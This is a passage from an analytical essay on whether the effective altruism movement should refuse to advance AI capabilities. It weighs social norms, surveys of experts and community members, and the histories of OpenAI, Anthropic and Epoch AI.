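The same worry came up in the comments on a series of short forum posts by Chris Leong, a critic of Mechanize. One commenter wrote that money can stop people from considering obvious alternatives while they sincerely believe they decided for other reasons, but added that no one could know whether this had happened to the founders. Another wrote that if optimists about AI can easily find lucrative opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic, their views may become fixed even if they are completely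 honest. Pessimists who live on AI safety grants face a similar problem, though a grant-funded researcher usually has much less to gain than the founder of a successful start-up.

A bright-line rule is also easier for outsiders to check than individual judgment. A regulator learns much more from hearing that effective altruists never work on frontier capabilities than from hearing that each of them has thought carefully about the matter, and she may take their warnings more seriously as a result.

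However, refusing to do capabilities work would lose the movement expertise. People who want to make AI systems safe need to know how engineers build them, and some of that knowledge is hard to get outside the companies. One forum user argued that capabilities work is the best way for many people to gain skills for safety work, and that someone who spent half her career on each would probably do more good than someone who avoided AI. Another doubted that most people with this plan ever move to safety work. Neither had figures, but the plan's value depends heavily on how many people make the switch, since those who don't will spend their whole careers on capabilities.

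A strict rule would also make it harder to disagree. Two researchers who published a critique of how scholars study existential risk wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether it would lose them funding or upset the people they criticised. Another person wrote that they still cared about effective charities and animals but no longer had a community where they wanted to discuss them, partly because the focus on AGI had got out of hand. These individual accounts don't show how common the experience is. But if sceptics about AI risk leave, the people who remain will look more united than the evidence justifies, and may take their own agreement as support for the rule.

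Bright-line rules work best when the cases are alike and people's mistakes all go in the same direction. People probably do err toward taking the job, because the financial incentives mostly favor it. But the cases differ, which is another reason to prefer a narrow rule to one covering all work that makes AI more capable.

People can also get some of the protection of a bright line by committing in advance. One forum user ran a cryptocurrency investment group whose members had pledged to give effective causes everything they made beyond $2 million after tax. The group expected nobody to trust its motives without such commitments. Before her first day, the engineer could similarly write down which projects she would refuse and what would make her resign, and give a copy to a friend who thinks she shouldn't take the job.

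### Social penalties

The same forum user had started that discussion by asking why they kept meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople at effective altruist gatherings. They thought everyone agreed that such work was about the worst legal thing a person could do, yet nobody seemed to lose status for it. They argued that people would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and asked why these people were treated differently. They were particularly puzzled that there was so little argument, because they expected a furious one if even a fifth of the community believed that ordinary capabilities work was terrible. But when they raised the ethics of selling AI with someone who did it, they got a shrug.

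One reply called ostracism a huge error, because safety-conscious employees had set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Others worried that shunning people who work on capabilities might turn them against those who work on safety, whom they greatly outnumber. The original poster answered that status among friends can matter more than numbers, and gave the example of having become vegan partly under social pressure from admired people.

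That is a good account of how the pressure would work, but a penalty within effective altruism only affects people who care what effective altruists think of them. It might well persuade the engineer to turn down the job, but it would not affect a rival applicant with no ties to the movement. It could also make persuasion harder. In a related discussion, one commenter warned that AI researchers who feel this kind of pressure may reasonably conclude that the people around them are in an ideological power struggle, and stop listening to their arguments.

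Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked for nearly the opposite. Eevee had overheard someone at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area joke that a friend at a large AI organisation was selling out. The post asked effective altruists not to scrutinise one another's career choices unless invited to, because outsiders rarely know a person's reasons and people respond badly to unsolicited advice. Many readers took this as a defence of capabilities researchers. Eevee then corrected the post to say that it was about people doing safety work at the big companies.

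The post's score fell below zero, while a reply by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reached 60. Habryka argued that most of a person's impact probably comes from their career, so it ought to affect their standing. He didn't want people who work on cutting-edge capabilities to be members in good standing unless they had a very good reason or contributed in another major way. He would still trade with them and sometimes ask their advice. He also thought it was wrong to pressure people with an implied social consensus, although it is hard to see how a community could withdraw good standing without one.

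The correction only partly changed his mind. He wrote that a company can call a job "AI safety" and then assign work that mainly brings in money, such as setting up RLHF. If so, a rule that exempts safety staff gives companies a reason to relabel jobs, and the movement would have to look at what people actually do.

Another commenter on Eevee's post thought that criticism was the best way to find out whether people were acting in good faith, because a thoughtful person will have answers. The commenter cited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave customers' money to causes linked to effective altruism, and said it could have been extremely valuable for people with suspicions to confront its staff. Someone else described meeting a capabilities developer from Anthropic who put the chance of doom at 50% and did not seem to have thought much about safety. If that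 account is accurate, he should have expected at least a few awkward questions. But one person found the whole exchange uncanny and wrote that it was the first time they had seriously thought of effective altruism as a sect.

Eevee's proposed norm protects too much. Another commenter gave the example of a friend who plans to engineer bird flu to spread between mammals. Nobody would wait for an invitation before objecting to that. But the good arguments in this exchange support speaking up, and most of them don't support exclusion. Telling the engineer that her AI work may be dangerous gives her information and lets her reply. Excluding her ends the conversation, and it makes sense only if the people doing it are confident that they are right about AI and about her job.

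### Hiring for shared values

After Mechanize launched, Leong proposed that organisations be more careful about whom they hire to forecast AI progress or evaluate models. He valued having people with different views at such organisations, because they correct one another's biases and can share information freely. But he argued that this works only if those who worry less about AI don't use what they learn to profit from speeding it up. He called Mechanize a "massive burning of the commons" and expected it to make fundraising harder for Epoch.

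One critic answered that the two aims conflict. If Epoch wants a range of opinion, some of its staff will think automating jobs is good for the world, and they may act on that. If it hires only people who think AI is near and dangerous, its forecasts will reflect the views it selected for. Another commenter suggested a compromise. Some people expect AI to take decades but think it will be dangerous when it comes. Others, including the commenter, think the risk is low but that even a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to hurry. An organisation could hire both groups and still have real disagreements about the future, but it would have few staff who think speed is good, and if they were right, theirs would be the view it most needed to hear.

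"Shared values" is also a vague criterion. One reader of Leong's posts thought that an attraction to money or a lack of self-awareness might predict trouble better than a person's philosophy, and Leong agreed that "value alignment" was a simplification. A vague criterion makes it easier to reject people who merely make others uncomfortable. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo accused the alignment organisation Resolution of giving in to "vague concerns about potential hires", though he acknowledged that the person he was criticising would probably describe this as trying to create a comfortable place to work.

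Screening out sceptics risks the closed-mindedness that one participant in the April 2025 argument warned about. But it risks excessive tolerance not to object when they start a company like Mechanize. The same participant thought the founders might still have a defence if they had never claimed to be more worried about AI than they were and had never taken money with explicit conditions. Barnett, at least, had been very open about his opinions.

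This suggests a more modest remedy than testing people's values. An organisation that fears its staff will use its work to speed up AI can put a restriction in their contracts, and a funder can attach one to a grant. For example, forecasters might agree not to start or join a company that trains AI models for a year after leaving. Sceptics could sign this and still argue that AI is safe. The restriction would bind only people who had agreed to it, so it wouldn't stop a founder who had never worked for such an organisation or taken its funders' money.

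## What experts and community members say when asked

The forum user who kept meeting AI salespeople at effective altruist gatherings assumed that almost everyone there thought such work was terrible. Nobody seems to have published a survey that could check this by asking effective altruists whether the movement should refuse capabilities work. Researchers have only asked related questions, such as which jobs people worried about AI should take and how fast AI should develop.

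### Eleven anonymous experts

The closest attempt to ask experts this question is 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, published by June 2023. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether those who want to help prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities, or avoid them. It chose the people it thought knew most about the issue, and it knew their views varied. Eleven replied.

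80,000 Hours did not count the answers, and most of the experts attached conditions, so the numbers here are approximate. Five were open to jobs that advance AI capabilities if the person took precautions or had something else to gain from them. Four advised against advancing capabilities, at least by default. The other two thought it depended on the kind of work.

The experts who were open to these jobs mostly thought that one more person would speed AI up very little. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so an extra researcher would add only a six-thousandth, while AI companies would gain someone who understood the risks and might rise to a position of influence. The same expert said the argument doesn't apply to big funders or whole companies.

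Even a six-thousandth could matter a great deal. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, one more would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half each year, six times the 14 minutes assumed for the engineer earlier. Someone who equates a day's acceleration with 170,000 deaths would count that as about 10,000 deaths a year. This figure may be too high, because progress probably rises less than proportionally and somebody else might have done the work. But one of the experts on the other side pointed out that top researchers contribute far more than average, so for them it could be too low.

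The most developed argument against capabilities work was that it leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve before AGI exists but only 10 years afterwards, when researchers can study AGI directly. If humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and somebody destroying the world with it, researchers can do half the work in those five years, but they need ten years beforehand for the other half. Anyone who brings AGI forward reduces the time they have beforehand. Bostrom, by contrast, sometimes wants to reach AGI sooner so that the productive research can begin. The disagreement is mainly about how much faster safety research will go once AGI exists, and how long people will have to do it.

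Experts who disagreed about jobs at AI companies all worried about how those jobs affect the people who take them. One who was fairly relaxed about junior roles had noticed that staff often come to believe alignment will be easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another would recommend taking a job to build skills only to someone who kept up friendships with people worried about AI.

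One expert thought the danger depends mostly on whether the leading companies can trust one another, so a capabilities job is worth taking if the employee makes one company think a rival is about 1% less likely to betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. It is hard to see how an employee could tell which she had achieved. The same expert advised people who can't judge such social situations to stay out of capabilities research.

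Even the strictest answers allowed exceptions. One expert considered it unacceptable, on any moral view, to publish capabilities advances or make AI companies look like a good investment, but still thought people could work for an AI company that kept its research secret and did not push the frontier. Another called it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that the friendliest company gets there first, but said some teams at much-criticised companies do helpful work. None of the eleven proposed excluding anyone from the movement.

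80,000 Hours picked people for their range of views, so the split of five, four and two doesn't measure how common each view was. But it does show that well-informed people who took the risk seriously disagreed in 2023, which is evidence that they had not settled on refusal.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours used the answers, along with a second survey, to write a career review in June 2023. It judged that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful", but guessed that it was right to recommend such jobs sometimes, and said it could easily change its mind. It substantially revised the review in August 2024, drawing on a third survey. The review gives no figures for the two follow-up surveys, so readers can't tell whether expert opinion changed between them.

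The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) still sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It says a job at one of these companies may be the best thing some readers could do, but some of the jobs might be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours favours roles in safety research, information security and writing the rules for releasing models safely. It steers people away from most other jobs there, including sales, fundraising, human resources and making models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it.

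It also endorses a rule of thumb against any work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards transformative AI, as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely. This is nearly the refusal norm, but treated as a default. 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive, because the work may reduce risk by more than it adds. The engineer who wants to make models better at long tasks should therefore probably turn down her offer, while a colleague hired to stop thieves from copying the models could accept.

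The review also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that the company is short of talent. If the work is harmful, doing it better than the next candidate would means doing more harm.

Parts of the advice are out of date. The list of leading companies dates from the summer of 2024. At that time, 80,000 Hours also thought that fine-tuning finished models and building applications sped up transformative AI less than training bigger models did. Eight months after the revision, Mechanize launched on the belief that existing models needed training on simulated jobs. If its founders are right, someone who relies on the review's distinction may underestimate how much such training speeds up AI.

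80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky's wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisation still advises against most jobs at those companies.

### Safety researchers who want AI to slow down

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did other work. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) conducted the researcher survey for the company and described it in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes both groups. The company recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong. To encourage replies, it offered to donate $40 for each alignment researcher with current grant funding and each effective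 altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Yet the researchers generally disagreed that everyone should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. They also tended to reject the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

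The survey didn't ask the researchers for their reasons. AE Studio's explanation is that companies are advancing capabilities so fast that alignment research can add little to the pace. The researchers may also have thought the safety benefits worth some acceleration, or been reluctant to condemn work they do for a living.

These answers don't show that respondents oppose the refusal norm, which covers work whose main effect is to make AI more capable. Someone could support the strictest version of that norm and still approve of an alignment project with a 5% chance of helping a company build a stronger model. AE Studio reported no result on these statements for the 250 other effective altruists, the people whom advocates of a movement-wide norm would mostly need to persuade.

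The researchers also misjudged their colleagues, predicting that they would see capabilities and alignment work as incompatible when most did not. A community can apparently believe it has a norm against mixing the two when few of its members hold that view. People who privately disagree might then keep quiet, which would make the norm look even stronger.

### How much effective altruists care about AI

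The 250 effective altruists made a similar mistake about the movement's priorities. Asked to rate how promising causes were on a five-point scale, they gave AI and other existential risks an average of 3.84, but predicted the average would be 4.43. They rated global health and animal welfare higher. Only about a quarter agreed that causes aimed at the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. This fits what the commenter said in April 2025, that effective altruism had less of an orthodoxy on AI than people supposed.

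In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who works on the much larger EA Survey disputed the finding. In that survey, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk among all respondents. AI risk and biosecurity ranked first among the most involved, who included more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations. The researcher interpreted this as a sign of a divided community rather than the lukewarm one AE Studio had seen.

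Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them very promising. The EA Survey asked how much of the movement's resources each should get, which forces people to think about tradeoffs. AE Studio conceded that the EA Survey's results were the better guide to action on this point.

The disagreement affects whether refusal could become a core commitment. If everyone who identifies with the movement counts as a member, the commitment would concern a cause that many members don't put first. If only the most involved people count, concern about AI would be much more widely shared, but the people deciding on the commitment would already agree that AI is the priority.

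For each cause listed in the 2024 EA Survey, at least half of respondents thought it should get significant resources or more, according to Rethink Priorities. But members' favourite causes don't reliably predict their views on capabilities work. Someone who puts AI safety first might apply to Anthropic for that reason, while someone who donates only to malaria charities might think nobody should work there.

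The most recent figures are from February 2026, when 59 of the people invited to a meeting for leaders in existential risk work gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of them chose the danger that some people use AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from taking over. One wanted to add a slowdown or pause as a separate category and spend much more on it.

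One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of beliefs and had pointed them to influential memos that promoted some of the same priorities. An organiser accepted that this could have had some effect, but thought many had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, we can't infer from a high estimate of the danger whether these people would forbid a colleague to take a job at OpenAI.

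### How fast AI researchers want to go

AI researchers outside the movement have answered a more direct question about pace. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals in October 2023, and the technology news site The Decoder reported their preferences on speed. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian outlet Playtech. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) appears to describe the same survey. For comparison, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults.

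| Who answered | When | For slowing, pausing or stopping | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | About 35% wanted slower progress | 27% preferred the current pace, and most of the rest wanted faster progress |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | Spring 2024 | Over 60% for a pause or dramatic slowdown | |
| American adults (Politico) | September 2026 | 48% for a pause | 31% for continuing, 22% didn't know |
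| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | Nearly 40% for slowing, and over half if those who would stop are included | |

In 2023 AI researchers had no consensus on the pace of AI progress, though the 15.6% who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by three to one. By late 2026 opinion seems to have shifted towards caution, but the evidence is thin. With only 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample could miss the true figure by about 10 percentage points, so the reported "over half" could easily be less than half. The pace itself has also changed, so someone who was happy with it in 2023 could want AI to go more slowly in 2026 without having changed her mind.

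Researchers can want a slowdown and still be optimistic about AI. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 29% expected it to be bad. Yet 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A researcher who holds both views has an obvious reason to want AI developed a little more slowly and safely.

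The wording of a question can also affect how worried AI researchers appear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from June and July 2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and about another 4% named aligning and controlling AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%. About 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

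O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they take the 3% as a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers, because the question allowed only one top worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still write down job losses because she thinks they're nearly certain. Their criticism of AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on human extinction is fairer. They point out that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and that a single number hides how unsure people are. Neither approach can show whether researchers think anyone should refuse to work on AI.

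### Who answers and who is missing

Most people who receive these surveys ignore them. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3% of those invited. If people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to reply, the results could be far off in either direction. A forum reader with similar doubts about AI Impacts' survey estimated that the organization had paid participants about $138,000, and suggested offering $100 each to 4,000 randomly chosen researchers instead. This would probably have raised the response rate, but it would have cost more than $138,000 if more than about a third of them had replied.

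Answers from respondents who work for AI companies are particularly hard to interpret. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They know more than outsiders about what the jobs involve, but they would also find it uncomfortable to conclude that nobody should take those jobs. It makes more sense to report their answers separately than to leave them out and lose that knowledge. Answers from people who live on AI safety grants should also be reported separately.

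Anonymity let the experts who answered 80,000 Hours criticise friends and employers without repercussions, but it also hides these interests. Readers can't tell whether the person who thought effective altruists worry too much about speeding up capabilities was working at Anthropic at the time, or whether the strictest critic had any first-hand experience of an AI company.

Surveys of effective altruists also miss most of those who have left. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 members support a refusal norm and 400 oppose it. If half of the opponents leave, support among the remaining members rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. There is some reason to expect such departures. Among people who were dissatisfied with the movement but still answered Rethink Priorities' survey, 16% complained that it concentrated too much on AI, existential risk or the long-term future.

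Nobody has measured whether a norm of refusing capabilities work would have the majority support that MacAskill found among the movement's leaders for the principles in his definition. A better survey could at least establish whether there is enough agreement to support making refusal a core commitment. It would need to describe particular jobs, because people who agree that "capabilities work" is bad may have different work in mind. It would also have to ask separately whether the engineer should turn down her offer and whether a conference should turn her away if she accepts. It should include former members as well as current ones.

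Even overwhelming support for a norm against advancing AI capabilities would not show that the norm was right. Whether refusing helps depends on how companies would respond if many effective altruists stopped applying, and few respondents have experience of that. Since effective altruists tend to read the same writers, a thousand answers may provide little more evidence than a dozen.

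## Three organisations with ties to effective altruism

Effective altruists have never had a norm of refusing to advance AI capabilities. In 2017 a funder linked to the movement gave OpenAI $30 million. By 2021 people close to that funder had founded Anthropic, and in 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI to start Mechanize. Several of the people involved explained their reasons publicly, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

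### OpenAI and the board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit a little over a year old. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

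Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from that partnership and much less from the research it would fund. It argued that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than groups that only tried to reduce risk. A funder who worked closely with OpenAI could also respond to developments nobody could foresee in 2017. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

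Open Philanthropy's forecast of OpenAI's importance was very good, but its published case for supporting OpenAI doesn't address whether doing so might bring dangerous AI sooner. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work advanced the state of the art and counted this in OpenAI's favour, because it wanted to be close to the few organisations doing such work. It also expected AI progress to be good for society on the whole.

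The people who decided on the grant had personal ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the money less than the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI.

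The money itself probably did little to speed up AI. One EA Forum commenter, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without it. The commenter thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have run short of money earlier, and raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019.

Another commenter disagreed, and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, 30 draws would give it a 26% chance of at least one success. If it already had $100 million, the same 30 draws would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could collect the $1 billion that its first funders had in theory promised, the 30 draws would make almost no difference. So the effect of the grant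 depends on how much of the promised money OpenAI could have collected.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. A defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and admitted that this was higher than most people's guesses. The defender didn't think the grant was why most of them worked there. But if the grant was responsible for even 1% of a six-month acceleration, it brought AI forward by nearly two days. At 170,000 lives a day, that is about 310,000 lives lost or saved, depending on whether faster AI is harmful or good.

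It is hard to establish how much good the grant did. According to the commenter who had talked to him, Karnofsky made room for safety concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. When OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, one forum user thought the grant had been worthwhile. Another replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. At the growth rate this user cited, 4.2 times a year, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be less than a thousandth of its 2027 total.

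Karnofsky was asked about the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI leaves less time to prepare. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force, calling that idea highly debatable, and said much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

A board seat did bring influence at first. About two years after its founding, OpenAI listed only four directors, including Karnofsky. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, he stepped down in 2021, after his wife co-founded a rival, and Helen Toner, who had worked under him at Open Philanthropy, took his place. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported that she later said they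 could no longer believe what he told them and had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

If her account is right, the board had no say in the launch that did most to set off the commercial race. Altman returned within days, and Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their seats, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley testified in Musk's case against OpenAI that doubts had grown about whether the non-profit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

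The day after the firing, one forum user wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman might come back and remove the safety-minded directors. Open Philanthropy's plan depended on OpenAI becoming important and the board keeping real power over it, and only the first happened. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a few years of access to a young organisation, which may have been worth $30 million, but no lasting control over what OpenAI built.

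### Anthropic and the case for being at the frontier

Dario and Daniela Amodei both worked at OpenAI before they and five others founded Anthropic. The movement's connections therefore helped build one frontier company and then its competitor. The Standard notes that Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX was an early investor in Anthropic.

Investors with ties to the movement matter much less to Anthropic now. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers, along with sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. A grant as large as the one to OpenAI would have covered about 15 hours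 of that spending. A refusal norm for investors would hardly affect Anthropic today, but it might have made a difference when the company was first raising money.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made the case for such a company in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough that rivals adopt them, try out policies that governments could later require, and learn from its own models what advanced AI can do. It can also attract staff who care about safety, which pressures other companies to behave better if they want to hire the same people.

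The usual objection is that Anthropic makes the race worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Karnofsky agrees that if AI development were like this, people who raced would be part of the problem. He thinks it isn't, because many people building AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks and others may not mind them. He expects that if Anthropic left the race, its rivals would celebrate and find it easier to recruit.

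He also considered what would happen if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, which would be close to a worldwide refusal norm. He expects that progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would work on capabilities. He would welcome the slowdown by itself, but he thinks the companies' loss of safety-minded people would make the world worse overall.

Karnofsky's estimate is much lower than that of the forum user who thought such people at OpenAI alone had brought AI forward by six months or more. Both think it was good to have these people inside the companies. But if the higher estimate is right, the safety benefits have to be very large to make up for the lost time, whereas small benefits would justify a slight acceleration. Neither gives a calculation that others could check.

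Karnofsky's argument is also a stronger defence of staying in the race than of entering it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that it was confident were advancing the field and working explicitly towards transformative AI. By 2025, Karnofsky's interviewer spoke of perhaps five leading companies, including Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's departure in 2025 would not have slowed the others down, the arrival of a strong third or fourth competitor could have sped them up when the field was smaller.

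Anthropic's commercial growth at least fits the objection. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times that of a year earlier, and a rival growing that fast gives other companies a reason to hurry. But those companies were also competing with each other. If Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought similar models from OpenAI or Google, some of the revenue only moved from one company to another.

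On the other side, Anthropic has produced some of the cheap measures Karnofsky described. 80,000 Hours mentions its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and Clio, which tracks how people use AI while protecting their privacy. These benefit Anthropic's own users, but that alone doesn't justify being at the frontier, because a filter on Claude doesn't stop someone who uses a competitor's model. The filter's value to the world depends on how many rivals copy it and whether they would have invented something similar anyway.

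Anthropic's position also lets it warn investors about AI risk. Its stock market filing describes the danger of a catastrophic AI incident with damages too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors may take that more seriously from a company that builds the models than from a campaign group. A critic can reply that it is odd to warn investors of this danger while asking them to fund more of the work that could cause it.

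The filing describes a structure meant to withstand commercial pressure. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. A company whose members are initially the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had become less enthusiastic about unusual governance structures and saw the trust as an experiment. OpenAI's directors also had formal power, but when they used it to dismiss Altman, the decision was reversed within a week.

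### What Anthropic's shares could do to the movement's judgement

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). By 11 November it was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026). A week later, ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) described the company as poised to go public.

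A large part of this wealth may go to charity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, written around March 2026, reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. It uses an estimate by Forbes that each holds about 1.8% of the company, and a valuation of $380 billion that is now well out of date. With the same percentages, the later valuations give these figures:

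| Valuation | One founder's shares | 80% of all seven founders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $7 billion | $38 billion |
| $965 billion (by June 2026) | $17 billion | $97 billion |
| $1.4 trillion (target, November 2026) | $25 billion | $141 billion |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because new investors have bought in since February and each founder's percentage has presumably shrunk. The target is also only what Anthropic hopes investors will pay. Still, $38 billion was already nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated.

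Anthropic's employees may give billions more. Transformer reports that nearly 30 of them, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

So far, most of this money is only expected. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving's biggest funder was still Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the shares could crash. But charities have already been talking to potential donors at AI companies and preparing for a windfall, according to Woo in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned that if a large increase in donations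 was coming, a dollar given before it would do more good than one given after. One forum user worried that people concerned with the long-term future depended too heavily on a single company's shares.

This gives the movement a financial stake in whether it should refuse to advance AI capabilities. At the target valuation, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the founders' intended charities about $1.4 billion. Even an honest person who runs one of those charities may find the case against working at Anthropic less convincing than she otherwise would, because a norm that condemned the company would also condemn the source of her budget and might offend the people who decide how to spend it.

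The problem is worse for organisations that are supposed to check on AI companies. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. Transformer expects charities whose safety work fits Anthropic's approach to benefit, and doubts that much money will reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests, but a funder could also turn PauseAI down because it disagrees with the group's strategy.

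Karnofsky acknowledged the worry about money, telling 80,000 Hours that people shouldn't simply trust him, though he added that ideology and personal history distort judgement too. His interviewer estimated the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. If Forbes's figure for Daniela Amodei's percentage is right, her shares would be worth about $25 billion at the target valuation, and she would keep about $5 billion after her pledge. Someone who gives away 80% of a fortune still has a large interest in its size, and perhaps a stronger moral interest, because she can tell herself that every extra billion will save lives.

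It might, and the donations belong among Anthropic's benefits. Suppose the founders gave the whole $141 billion to malaria nets at the price used earlier, about seven lives for $50,000. They would save around 20 million lives if nets stayed that cheap, which they wouldn't, because a sum that large would soon pay for all the easiest cases. Someone who counts each day of acceleration as 170,000 deaths would say that saving 20 million lives offsets about 116 days. On that view, the donations make up for Anthropic's effect many times over if it has brought powerful AI forward by a week, but not if it has done so by more than four months.

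### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI was less directly connected to capabilities than either company, because it measured AI and didn't build it. One of its major funders was Open Philanthropy. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had helped start the organisation to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

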